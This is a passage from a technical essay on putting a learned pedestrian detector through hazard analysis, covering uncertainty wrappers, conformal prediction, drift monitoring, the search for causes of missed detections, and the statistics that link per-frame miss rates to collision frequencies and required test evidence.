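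### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed using an uncertainty wrapper instead of the model's own confidence score. The wrapper is a separate program around the model that estimates how likely the current output is to be wrong. It treats the model as a black box and covers the same three sources of uncertainty as Molloy and McDermid: model fit, input quality and scope.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) applies wrappers to pedestrian detection in simulated German streets. Engineers first list conditions that could affect the detector, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree uses these conditions to divide the inputs into groups with similar error rates. The engineers then count the errors in each group on fresh labelled data that represent the intended use. For each group, the wrapper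 reports an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level, and this bound is higher than the observed rate.

Suppose one group contains 200 independent labelled frames and the detector got all of them right. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bound is

1 − 0.001^(1/200) = 3.4%

because a detector with a true error rate of 3.4% would still get through 200 frames without an error once in a thousand attempts. The wrapper then attaches 3.4% to every later frame in this group. The bound applies to the group's average, and only if the labelled frames were representative. It does not apply to an individual frame, so a group called "night without rain" could still mix lit streets with much more dangerous unlit ones.

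The groups also have sharp boundaries, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres can get a very different estimate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth this out. All of them worked, but they were harder to interpret and took more computation. Distance is also an awkward condition because the car needs another sensor to measure how far away a missed pedestrian is, whereas it can measure rain whether or not the detector has detected anyone.

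*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies wrappers to series of ten images of a traffic sign, taken as a car approaches it. The network misclassified 7.9% of the individual images, and a majority vote over the images so far reduced this to 5.6%. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper put the error probability at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

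However, the 99.9% deserves some caution. Groß and colleagues took the images for the bounds from 392 filmed approaches and altered each approach in 28 ways, adding rain, darkness, dirt and so on. Many of the images were therefore closely related, and a bound that treats them as independent would be too low. Groß and colleagues also left out the wrapper's scope check, because all their images were within scope by design.

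A wrapper gives a HAZOP team a parameter with a current value and a limit the team can choose, such as "estimated error probability above 5%". The team could also help decide which conditions the wrapper monitors. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) takes these conditions from a hazard analysis and a fault tree. A Bayesian network then combines them with current observations of the surroundings to estimate how well an object detector is performing during automated parking.

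### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal assumptions about the data.

Suppose a model gives each frame a probability that a pedestrian is present, and the developers want sets of answers that include the correct one 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled frames and find the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If it is 30%, the set for a new frame contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A frame with a 90% probability of a pedestrian gets the set "pedestrian". A frame with a 60% probability gets both answers, meaning "undecided". The car can detect an undecided frame as it happens,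 so a team could reasonably give it a row in the hazard analysis.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new frame must be like one more draw from the same pool as the 99 labelled frames. Even then, the guarantee is an average over many draws of labelled and new frames. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people mistakenly describe it as applying to a particular prediction set. For the summer commuters, who take 10% of their frames at night, a 90% guarantee would hold even if every prediction set were wrong at night and right at all other times.

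A stronger version of the method can't fully fix this. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) includes a theorem that coverage for every individual input is impossible without degenerate sets, and a braking system can't use a set that always contains both answers. Engineers can instead get a separate guarantee for each group of inputs.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tried this with weather conditions, in a project that is still in progress. They used conformal risk control, a related method that limits the average share of objects a detector misses. It chooses the highest score threshold t for which

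n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled images, R(t) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the permitted share. Taylor and colleagues set α at 20%.

| Test images | Misses with a shared threshold | Misses with a threshold for each condition | False alarms per image with the separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, snow and sand | 25.1% in fog | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
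| Night | 28% to 36%, with a threshold from clear days | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The separate thresholds restored the guarantee, but at night they produced at least 43 false alarms per image, too many for any braking system to use. The car also has to identify the current weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. If the network fails to propose a box for more than 20% of the objects, no threshold can meet the limit.

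Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared wrappers with conformal prediction. They found that wrappers gave the most reliable estimates of the probability of an error, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide, and that combining the two methods gave the best prediction sets.

### When did performance fall?

A low confidence score occurs in a particular frame, but a gradual fall in performance does not. Suppose a coating on the camera lens slowly turns cloudy and the detector's miss rate rises from 2% to 3%. There is no particular frame in which this deviation begins. A third of the misses are now additional ones, but each looks just like the misses that the developers had accepted.

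A rate exists only over a stretch of driving, so the team has to choose how many frames to count. With too few, chance hides the change. Statisticians handle this by fixing two risks in advance. The developers might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 2%, and want an 80% chance of an alarm when it has reached 3%. The number of labelled frames they need is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

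Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve with 95% and 80% of its area below them. For a rise from 2% to 3%:

n = [1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.171]² / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

In 1,400 frames that contain a pedestrian, the developers would expect 28 misses at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and they would raise the alarm at 37 or more. Detecting a small change takes many more frames than detecting a large one.

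| Miss rate rises from 2% to | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | About 5,200 |
| 3% | About 1,400 |
| 5.6% | About 140 |

These numbers again assume independent frames. If each pedestrian appears in 100 consecutive frames, 1,400 frames might show only 14 people. Groß and colleagues found that errors in successive images are strongly dependent, because rain or dirt affects all of them. Taking one frame from each of 1,400 encounters with different pedestrians would be safer.

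Finding those frames also takes a lot of work. The developers can't use the detector to find frames with pedestrians, because it would leave out the ones it had missed. If 5% of frames contain a pedestrian, somebody has to look through about 28,000 randomly chosen frames. If the developers repeat the test every month on new frames, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the miss rate never changes.

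A real alarm is ambiguous as well, because the winter delivery firm has a miss rate of 5.6% even with an unchanged detector. The developers would need a separate sample for each lighting condition to find out whether the detector itself has got worse.

### Monitoring without labels

Labels are slow and expensive to obtain, so many monitoring systems measure a proxy that their designers hope will change with the error rate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes methods that compare current inputs with earlier ones. These methods need no labels, but the shifts they detect may not affect performance.

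One such method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, could compare the brightness of this month's frames with that of the test frames. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With a million frames on each side, a gap of only 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant, although it would hardly affect pedestrian safety. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests that Eck and colleagues ran on deployed supply-chain models in 2022. All of them were highly significant, but none was meaningful for operations.

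The weather results from Mahin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Fog and night both look very different from a clear day, so an input monitor could raise the same alarm for both. YOLO11m's average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, did not fall in fog when averaged over four classes of object, but it fell by 54% at night. For people alone, it fell by 10% in fog.

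Confidence scores are another possible proxy. If they are calibrated, their average estimates the share of reports that are correct. For YOLO11m's reports of people, this share was 75% on clear days and 74% at night, while the share of people it detected fell from 55% to 36%. Even a perfect estimate of the share of correct reports would have shown almost none of this decline, because a miss "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues put it.

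A second sensor can leave such a trace. Suppose the camera misses 2% of pedestrians and the car also has a radar that misses 5%, independently of the camera. The radar then detects someone the camera misses in 1.9% of frames with a pedestrian. If the camera's miss rate rises to 3%, this figure rises to 2.85%, so it is a good proxy for the miss rate. But if the additional misses happen in heavy rain and the radar misses the same people, the figure stays at 1.9%. The radar's own false alarms also look like camera misses until somebody checks them.

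Engineers can compare models instead of sensors. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, and reports good results on standard benchmarks and hospital data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) adapts statistical process control, which factories use to detect drift in production lines, but tests the method only in simulations. Neither paper shows how well a monitor would track a pedestrian detector's miss rate. Until someone measures that on labelled street images, an alarm from a proxy is best treated as a reason to collect labels.

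### What to write in the row

In the flowchart from the New South Wales Department of Planning, the team asks whether the operator would know about a deviation. For a learned component, the answer depends heavily on the wording.

| Deviation | How somebody would know | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A box stays between 0.3 and 0.5 for ten frames | The car reads the scores | Half a second |
| Estimated error probability above 5% | The uncertainty wrapper reports it | Immediately |
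| Inputs other than those in the test data | A drift monitor compares distributions | After enough frames to compare |
| More than 2% of pedestrians' frames missed | People label a sample | After about 1,400 independent frames, if the rate is 3% |

A team shouldn't replace the row about misses with the "inputs" row, because either deviation can occur without the other. The row about misses also needs more detail than a "no flow" row. It should state the old rate, the rise the team wants to detect, the number of labelled frames, and the accepted chance of a false alarm. Without these, two engineers could disagree about whether 35 misses in 1,400 frames meant that the deviation had occurred.

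## Does a statistical error have causes that a hazard analysis can name?

A team that has written a row for missed pedestrians still has to fill in the causes column. Analysts have put very different things there. Molloy and McDermid entered "incorrect interpretation of camera data" in every row, Qi and colleagues listed labelling mistakes, and a team studying the pedestrian detector might write "low sun". Only some of these entries name a cause the way "blocked pipe" does in a row about cooling water.

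### Three kinds of cause and a removal test

A miss can result from a condition in the scene, such as glare or a parked car that hides half of the pedestrian. It can also result from a flaw in development, such as wrong labels or a training set without night scenes, or from a property of the model, such as poor generalisation.

A blocked pipe is a cause of "no flow" because clearing the blockage would let the water flow. A team can test a supposed cause of the detector's misses in the same way, by asking whether removing it would eliminate a particular miss or a particular share of the misses.

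For a scene condition, the answer takes some arithmetic. Suppose the developers test the detector on 10,000 frames with pedestrians, in the summer commuters' mix, and it misses 200. The test set includes 300 frames from unlit streets at night, where the miss rate is 30%, and 700 from lit streets at night, where it is 5%. The detector therefore misses 90 frames on unlit streets, and it is tempting to blame the darkness for all of them. But with street lighting it would presumably still miss 5% of those frames:

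misses that disappear = 300 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 75

So darkness accounts for about 75 of the 200 misses, and nobody can say which 75 of the 90 they are.

To test whether a development flaw causes misses, the developers have to repair it, retrain the detector and count the misses again. Because training is partly random, a fair test needs several detectors trained with the flaw and several without it. For example, if detectors trained on the wrong labels miss 200 frames on average and those trained on corrected labels miss 180, the wrong labels account for about 20 misses.

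Properties of the model often fail the test because nobody can remove them separately from the errors. Saying that a detector generalises better more or less means that it misses fewer pedestrians in unfamiliar scenes, so "poor generalisation" only restates the problem. More specific properties can pass. If the developers lower the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, they recover every miss whose box scored between those values, but also get more false alarms. "Too few layers" also passes if a deeper network misses fewer pedestrians.

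One miss can have several causes that pass. A pedestrian in a dark coat might have been detected if there had been a street lamp, or if the training data had included more dark coats. The shares of misses attributed to different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%. Sometimes no single cause passes, for example when glare and a parked car would each have been enough to hide the pedestrian. Process engineers have the same difficulty when two closed valves block the same pipe.

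### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Under the car standard ISO 21448, analysts look for a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition that activates it, whereas in a conventional analysis they look for a fault. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces the standard's definitions. A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification, meaning wrong or incomplete requirements, or a performance insufficiency, meaning a limit on what the technology can do.

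A triggering condition is a combination of scene conditions that leads to a hazardous output. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains that the triggering condition for a false negative includes the missed object and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. It doesn't include everything the camera can see. An obstacle's colour, for example, changes the image but may have nothing to do with a particular miss. The removal test is one way to decide whether a condition contributed.

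For the pedestrian detector, the chain could look like this:

| Part of the causal model | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Performance insufficiency | The detector is poor at separating dark clothing from a dark background |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit street |
| Output error | Misses in enough consecutive frames to delay braking |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake in time |
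| Condition that turns this into harm | The pedestrian is in the car's path |

Both halves of the cause, the triggering condition and the insufficiency, are necessary. The same detector would find the same coat at noon, and a better detector would find it at night. When the row lists both, a tester can stage the scene and a designer can make the car drive more slowly on unlit streets. They rely mostly on the triggering condition, since the insufficiency alone is close to a restatement of the miss.

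An insufficiency of specification is easier to repair. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of a detection range inadequate for the conditions the car will drive in. Engineers can correct the requirement, although they may then need a better detector to meet it.

ISO 21448 also recommends methods for finding insufficiencies and triggers. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists several as relevant to a path planner, including reviews of requirements, operating conditions, dependencies between functions and experience from the field. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a Bayesian network in which experts link scene conditions to false positives and false negatives. Learning the links from data alone is hard because the number of possible networks grows exponentially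 with the number of variables. Most of these methods depend on the imagination of the people involved, as a HAZOP does.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* points out that the standard does not cover deliberate attacks. A sticker that hides its wearer from the detector would easily pass the removal test, but a separate security analysis has to cover it.

### Misses without a known trigger

Suppose the analysts can explain 95 of the 200 misses, 75 by darkness and 20 by wrong labels. Formally, the other 105 have triggering conditions too, because a triggering condition always includes the missed pedestrian. But if the analysts can't add anything to that, the trigger is "a pedestrian is in view", which was also true of the 9,800 frames that the detector got right. At the other extreme, they could describe a missed frame down to the last pixel. The detector doesn't change, so it would miss the pedestrian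 in that frame every time, but the frame will never occur again. A useful trigger has to be common enough to recur and specific enough to raise the miss rate noticeably.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that nobody has identified. It divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the goal as shrinking the two unsafe areas by first identifying unknown hazards and then reducing the risk from the known ones. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown unsafe scenarios as the standard's original feature.

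The 105 unexplained misses fit this scheme awkwardly. The developers know about them and have the frames, but they don't know which future scenes will produce more. "Unknown" seems the better label, because a designer needs to know which scenes those will be.

Developers can finish the process without explaining every miss. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, they test for unknown scenarios, evaluate the remaining risk, change the system if the risk is too high, and keep looking for problems once the car is in use. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adds that the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal. The analysis therefore still counts misses without a known trigger, even when the team has no cause to list.

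System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, mostly moves this problem into its causal scenarios. It starts from control actions instead of component failures. Analysts first look for actions that are unsafe in a particular context, such as "the car does not brake when a pedestrian is in its path", and they don't have to decide whether the deviation is a single miss or a miss rate. They then write causal scenarios that explain how the unsafe action could come about. In one of these, the braking system receives no report of a pedestrian because the detector has missed one, and an analyst who wants to explain the miss has the same three kinds of cause to choose from. STPA still has an advantage for a case like the Tempe crash, because the same scenarios cover the braking rules and the human operator. The team can also put a constraint on the braking system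 without having explained the miss.

### Searching for error slices

Developers can also work backwards from the errors to look for triggers. An error slice is a describable group of inputs on which a model errs much more often than average, such as "pedestrians partly hidden by cars". Some search programs group similar images, and a person or a language model then describes each group. Others attach descriptions to all the images, then search for combinations of descriptions with many errors.

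Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, applied the second approach to pedestrians in street images. They chose attributes that matter for safety, such as age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. Where the datasets lacked this information, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each pedestrian. They then ran a search for attributes, alone or in pairs, with high error rates. The table shows the worst of the top five groups for two models. The average error rates and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

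| Model and test images | Average error rate | Pedestrians in the group | Error rate in the group | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN on BDD100K | 5.7% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 55% |
| SETR on Cityscapes | 1.5% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 65% |

If the error rate in these groups fell to that of the other pedestrians, total errors would fall by about 48% for the first model and 61% for the second. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak groups. This is good evidence that a group that can be named can account for a large part of an error rate.

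The exact shares are less certain. CLIP often mislabels people, and human checks of 60 images per attribute suggested that only 55% of the Cityscapes pedestrians it labelled as dark-skinned actually were. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for such mistakes, but in their tests the correction sometimes overestimated a group's error rate. On celebrity portraits, for example, the corrected error rate for people with a hat and no beard was 69%, while the true rate was 51%. They also removed small pedestrians from the street images, partly because size would otherwise have dominated the search, so the figures leave out many distant people. The search also can't find a group defined by an attribute that isn't on the list.

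*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) generates attributes automatically and searches for combinations that contain at least ten images. It reports about 500 distinct error slices for CLIP in image classification. The paper divides errors into two main types, based on interviews with engineers and an analysis of common errors. Some come from the data, such as rare cases and misleading correlations, and others from the difficulty of the task, such as hidden or very small objects.

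With thousands of combinations, some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose the pedestrian detector's misses were random, at 2% in every group, and a program checked 3,666 groups of 50 frames. The probability that a group contains four or more misses is 1.8%, so about 65 groups would have a miss rate of at least 8%. An analyst could probably suggest a plausible cause for many of them.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to filter out such groups. A language model proposes descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a second model scores how well each object fits them. The program keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent, and the result for cars behind trees was inconclusive because there were too few of them.

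To test the method, Zhang and colleagues ran four object detectors and a segmentation model on more than 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers defined 21 groups of detection errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours checking the images for these and for another 21 groups of segmentation errors. The table compares the resulting descriptions with those of HiBug2.

| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
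| Descriptions produced | 102 | 3,666 |
| Descriptions that matched an expert group | 74% | 36% |
| Expert groups recovered | 90% | 71% |
| Share of the ten best-fitting objects that belonged to the group | 73% | 63% |

The language model that proposed GH-ESD's descriptions also decided whether a description matched an expert group. GH-ESD's advantage is smaller in the last row, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

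Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the expert groups with the correct answer, so that the benchmark would test only known groups. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, but it means the benchmark can't be used to measure what share of a detector's errors belongs to no group, which is the most important number for a causes column. They acknowledge that the possible descriptions are open-ended and that a generated list may be incomplete.

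They also tried to repair a weakness by retraining a detector with extra weight on images in which a person probably hid part of a bicycle. Average precision for all bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. As a removal test, this suggests that a shortage of such images contributed to the weakness, though some of the improvement could have come from the learning rate, which was five times as high in the weighted version.

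### How often the explanations hold

A search program may find a real cluster of errors and still lead people to the wrong description. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this directly, which the newer studies mostly do not. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images, some found by the search programs Domino and PlaneSpot and others made up of randomly chosen errors for comparison. For each group, a student described where the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then collected other images that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general.

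| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% (70 of 136) |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Students produced 180 descriptions, but 44 had too few matching images to test.

A description's fit to the images did not predict whether it was correct. Even descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct only 60% of the time. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs look for errors. A program may pick out the few snowy images that the model got wrong, so the student concludes that snow is the problem even though the model handles most snowy images correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) gives the same warning. Also, all three students who looked at a group of images agreed on its description in only a quarter of cases.

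A HAZOP team that looks through missed frames and writes down what they seem to have in common is doing roughly what the students did with random errors. The 35% result is a good reason to test an entry on new frames before spending money on it.

Even a correct description of an error may not identify its cause. Suppose the detector misses 6% of pedestrians with umbrellas and 2% of those without. Umbrellas might cause the extra misses, but people also carry them in the rain, which blurs the image. To check, the developers could pair each frame that contains an umbrella with one that doesn't, matched for rain and distance. If the miss rates in the matched frames differ by only half a percentage point, umbrellas explain little of the original four-point gap, and adding them to the training data would do little to close it.

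Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, applied this kind of matching to about 24,000 simulated pedestrians. The simulator used a limited set of digital figures, and the model recognised some figures less well than others. Gannamaneni et al. paired pedestrians that were similar in distance, visibility and size, among other things. The figure itself was the reason for the difference in only some cases. Matching is the closest practical version of the removal test for scene conditions, but it works only for recorded attributes.

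### Tracing a miss to training images

A team that suspects the training data can try to find the images responsible for a miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the most direct method, the removal test, in which the team removes one training image, retrains the model, and checks whether the output changes. Testing a million images this way would take a million training runs.

A cheaper method, datamodels, trains many models on random subsets of the data. A linear regression then estimates how the presence of each image changes the output for the missed frame:

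predicted score = b + Σ wᵢ × zᵢ

Here b is a constant, zᵢ is 1 if image i was in the training set and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the estimated influence of that image. Suppose a missed pedestrian scored 0.42, below the threshold of 0.5, and three wrongly labelled images each have a weight of −0.04. Without them, the predicted score rises to 0.54 and the detector finds the pedestrian. The developers then have a cause they can correct. But the same low score could come from 5,000 correctly labelled images with weights of −0.00002 each. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and removing all of them would probably cause new errors elsewhere.

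Training all these models still takes a lot of compute, so researchers use approximations. One, TRAK, needs only a small number of trained models. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), its ranking of training examples can differ significantly from the true one, but it separates examples with a large influence from those with a small one, which is enough to find the three wrong labels. Other methods follow training step by step, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) warns that the size and origin of their errors are unknown. One source of error is a formula that doesn't match how the developers actually trained the model.

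Tests on language models show that tracing can work when an error has a definite source in the training data. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removed the ten training examples that tracing ranked highest for each subject and retrained the model. The retrained model gave the planted answers less often than it did when simpler methods chose the examples to remove.

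The results also depend on what the analyst traces. In one experiment in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a random choice of training examples was right 11% of the time. A tracing method was right for 15% of its top-ranked examples when it traced the model's whole response, and for 34% when it traced the margin in favour of the model's answer.

None of this shows how well tracing would explain an ordinary missed pedestrian, for which nobody has planted a cause. These methods also can't point directly to images missing from the training set, as when a detector misses wheelchair users because it was trained on no images of them.

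### Does every miss have a cause?

One position is that every miss has a cause that analysts haven't found yet. The detector is a fixed network, so the frame and the network together fully determine each miss. Slice searches have found nameable groups among errors that looked scattered, and better searches should find more. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software with learned models, argues that model mistakes are usually not random. It gives the example of an obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users, an important pattern that an analyst would miss by treating those failures as bad luck.

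On the opposing view, each miss has a cause in this sense, but the cause is not always useful. A complete explanation might list millions of network weights and the brightness of every pixel, and an engineer can't check that list for a fault as they would check for a blocked pipe. Where the images of the two classes overlap, even a perfect explanation would not lead to a better rule. *Planning for Mistakes* also supports this view, because it advises designers to treat a model as a component that may fail "for unknown reasons at unknown times".

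These positions differ mainly on what counts as a cause. The practical question is how much of the unexplained part further work would explain. Developers could partly test this by training the detector ten times on the same images, from different random starting values. If all ten detectors miss a frame, there is probably something worth looking for in the frame, the data or the design of the network. If only one misses it, the miss depended on the starting values, and changing them would fix this frame but probably cause misses on others. According to *Planning for Mistakes*, models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, which is a reason to search. The paper gives no figures, and the answer may well differ between detectors.

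For the HAZOP row, the 200 misses in the example would lead to entries like these:

| Cause | Evidence | Misses explained | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit street at night | Comparison with similar frames from lit streets | About 75 | Add unlit scenes to the training data; drive more slowly there |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Retraining with corrected labels | About 20 | Correct the labels and check new ones |
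| None found | Search by lighting, occlusion, clothing and distance | About 105 left | Depends on the position |

Someone who believes that every miss has a usable cause would write "not yet known" in the last row, name a person to continue the search, and keep the row open. But a team under pressure to close the row may enter the first plausible explanation, and the students' results suggest that such explanations are often wrong. Someone who believes in a residue without usable causes would enter a rate of 1.05% and work on detecting misses or limiting their consequences. The risk there is that the residue contains another group that nobody has noticed. If 20 of the 105 frames show wheelchair users, and the test set contains no others, the detector has missed every wheelchair user in the test set. A search by lighting, occlusion, clothing and distance could easily fail to reveal this.

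The better entry is probably a rate and a list of what the team has searched for. The car will be on the road while the search continues, so the analysis needs the rate whether or not the search finds a cause. The next team can use the list to see what nobody has looked for. The entry also has to state the mix of frames the rate is based on, which here is the summer commuters' mix.

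## How does an error rate become the frequency of a hazardous event?

An analyst can't put a rate of missed frames straight into a risk matrix or a layers-of-protection calculation, whether it is the full 2% or the 1.05% without a known cause. Both need a number of dangerous events per hour or per year. Getting there takes a chain of three terms:

hazardous events per hour = F × L × N

- F is how often the dangerous situation arises. For the pedestrian detector, this is how often per hour of driving someone enters the car's path and the car has to brake.
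- L is the chance that, in such a situation, the detector's misses last long enough to prevent timely braking.
- N is the chance that nothing else then prevents the collision, such as the driver braking or the pedestrian jumping back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the situation arises once in 1,000 hours, that nothing else intervenes in one case in ten, and that the manufacturer tolerates one such collision in 100 million hours. The detector's share of the chain can then be at most

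L = 10⁻⁸ / (0.001 × 0.1) = 0.0001

or one situation in 10,000.

The formula looks like the one for the cooling line, but the terms are in a different order. At T2, the initiating event was the deviation itself, the loss of cooling water. Here the initiating event is a person crossing the road, which is not a failure. The deviation comes second, as the failure of a protective function when the car needs it, so L is a probability of failure on demand. N also has to be the chance given that the detector has already failed, because darkness can impair both the detector and the driver.

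The same formula applies to false alarms, but its first term is very different. At 20 frames per second, the detector processes 72,000 frames an hour, nearly all of them with nobody in the car's path. If one frame in a million produced a false alarm, one would occur about every 14 hours. Whether a false alarm causes a crash depends on how long it lasts and on whether another car is following too closely to stop.

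### Ten missed frames in a row

Traffic data can supply F, and accident research can supply a rough N. L is harder. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and a detection in any of the next ten frames would still let the car stop. Harm then needs ten misses in a row. If each frame has a 2% chance of a miss, independently of the others, the chance is

L = 0.02¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

With the invented values for F and N, the car would have one such collision in 10²¹ hours, several million times the age of the universe. Such a result is a reason to recheck the assumptions.

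Now suppose that the detector never finds 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because of what they are wearing, and misses the other 99% in about 1% of frames, independently. The average is still 2%:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0101 = 0.02

But L is now almost exactly 0.01, because the car fails to brake for everyone in the first group. The car would have one collision per million hours, a hundred times the rate the manufacturer tolerates.

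Between these extremes, L depends on how finely the average is divided. The middle rows of the table use the miss rates for the summer commuters' frames and assume that misses are independent within each condition.

| How the misses are distributed | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|
| 2% in every frame | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 0.5% by day, 2% at dusk, 12.5% at night | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| The same, with night split into lit streets (5%) and unlit streets (30%) | 1 in 6 million |
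| 1% of pedestrians never found, about 1% of frames missed for the rest | 1 in 100 |

All four rows have an average error rate of 2%. Raising a rate to the tenth power makes small rates negligible, so the group with the highest rate dominates the result. In the third row, unlit streets account for 3% of the frames but practically all of the ten-frame runs of errors. If some unlit streets have higher error rates than others, the true chance of such a run is even higher, and nobody knows when the frames have been divided into fine enough groups.

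Labelled video is more useful here than single frames, because developers can use it to count how often one miss follows another. If misses were independent, a miss would be followed by another 2% of the time. If that happens half the time instead, a simple model in which each frame depends only on the one before gives L = 0.02 × 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 26,000. At 90%, L rises to about 1 in 130. The safest method is to treat each encounter as one trial and count the encounters in which the detector missed ten frames in a row. This needs no assumption about how frames are related, but it leaves far fewer trials.

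### How much testing a rate needs

Suppose the detector goes through n independent encounters without a single failure. If its true chance of failing is L, the probability of this clean record is (1 − L)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than L, the developers need this probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L) ≈ 3 / L

To show that the detector fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, the developers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 if it fails once. Counting frames instead of encounters would be a serious mistake, because 30,000 frames are only 25 minutes of video. The encounters must also follow the operational profile. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developers retrain the network, because the retrained network may miss different people.

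The 3/L rule also works for hours of operation, and engineers sometimes use it this way to justify a safety integrity level (SIL) for equipment already in service. They set the required level in a hazard and risk analysis, mainly from the consequences of a failure and the other protection available. Braband and Schäbe point out that this analysis treats the control system as a black box, so a learned component can need a SIL like any other. They quote 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. By the rule, these figures support rates of at most one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 100 million hours.

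A single car running day and night would take about 340 years to reach the first figure and 34,000 to reach the second. A million cars with the same network, each driven for an hour a day, would take three days to reach the first and 300 days to reach the second, but they would be on the road before there was evidence that they were safe. Braband and Schäbe report that this many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that someone has to analyse the model itself.

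Developers can reduce the testing they need by measuring each term of the chain separately. The table gives the failure-free evidence that would support the example's limit of one collision in 100 million hours.

| What the developers count | Evidence needed | What they must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions of this kind | 300 million hours on the road | Neither F, L nor N |
| Road situations in which the misses last too long | 30 million hours on the road | N |
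| Staged encounters in which the misses last too long | 30,000 encounters | N, F, and that the staged encounters match real ones |
| Single missed frames | 6 frames | N, F, and that misses are independent |

In the last row, if misses were independent, a detector could miss just under 40% of frames and have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ten misses in a row. Six frames without a miss are enough to support a rate of 40% at 95% confidence. No engineer would accept so short a test, but it follows from the same arithmetic as the 30,000 encounters. Almost all of the reduction comes from assuming independence, which six frames cannot test.

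### From a HAZOP row to a fault tree

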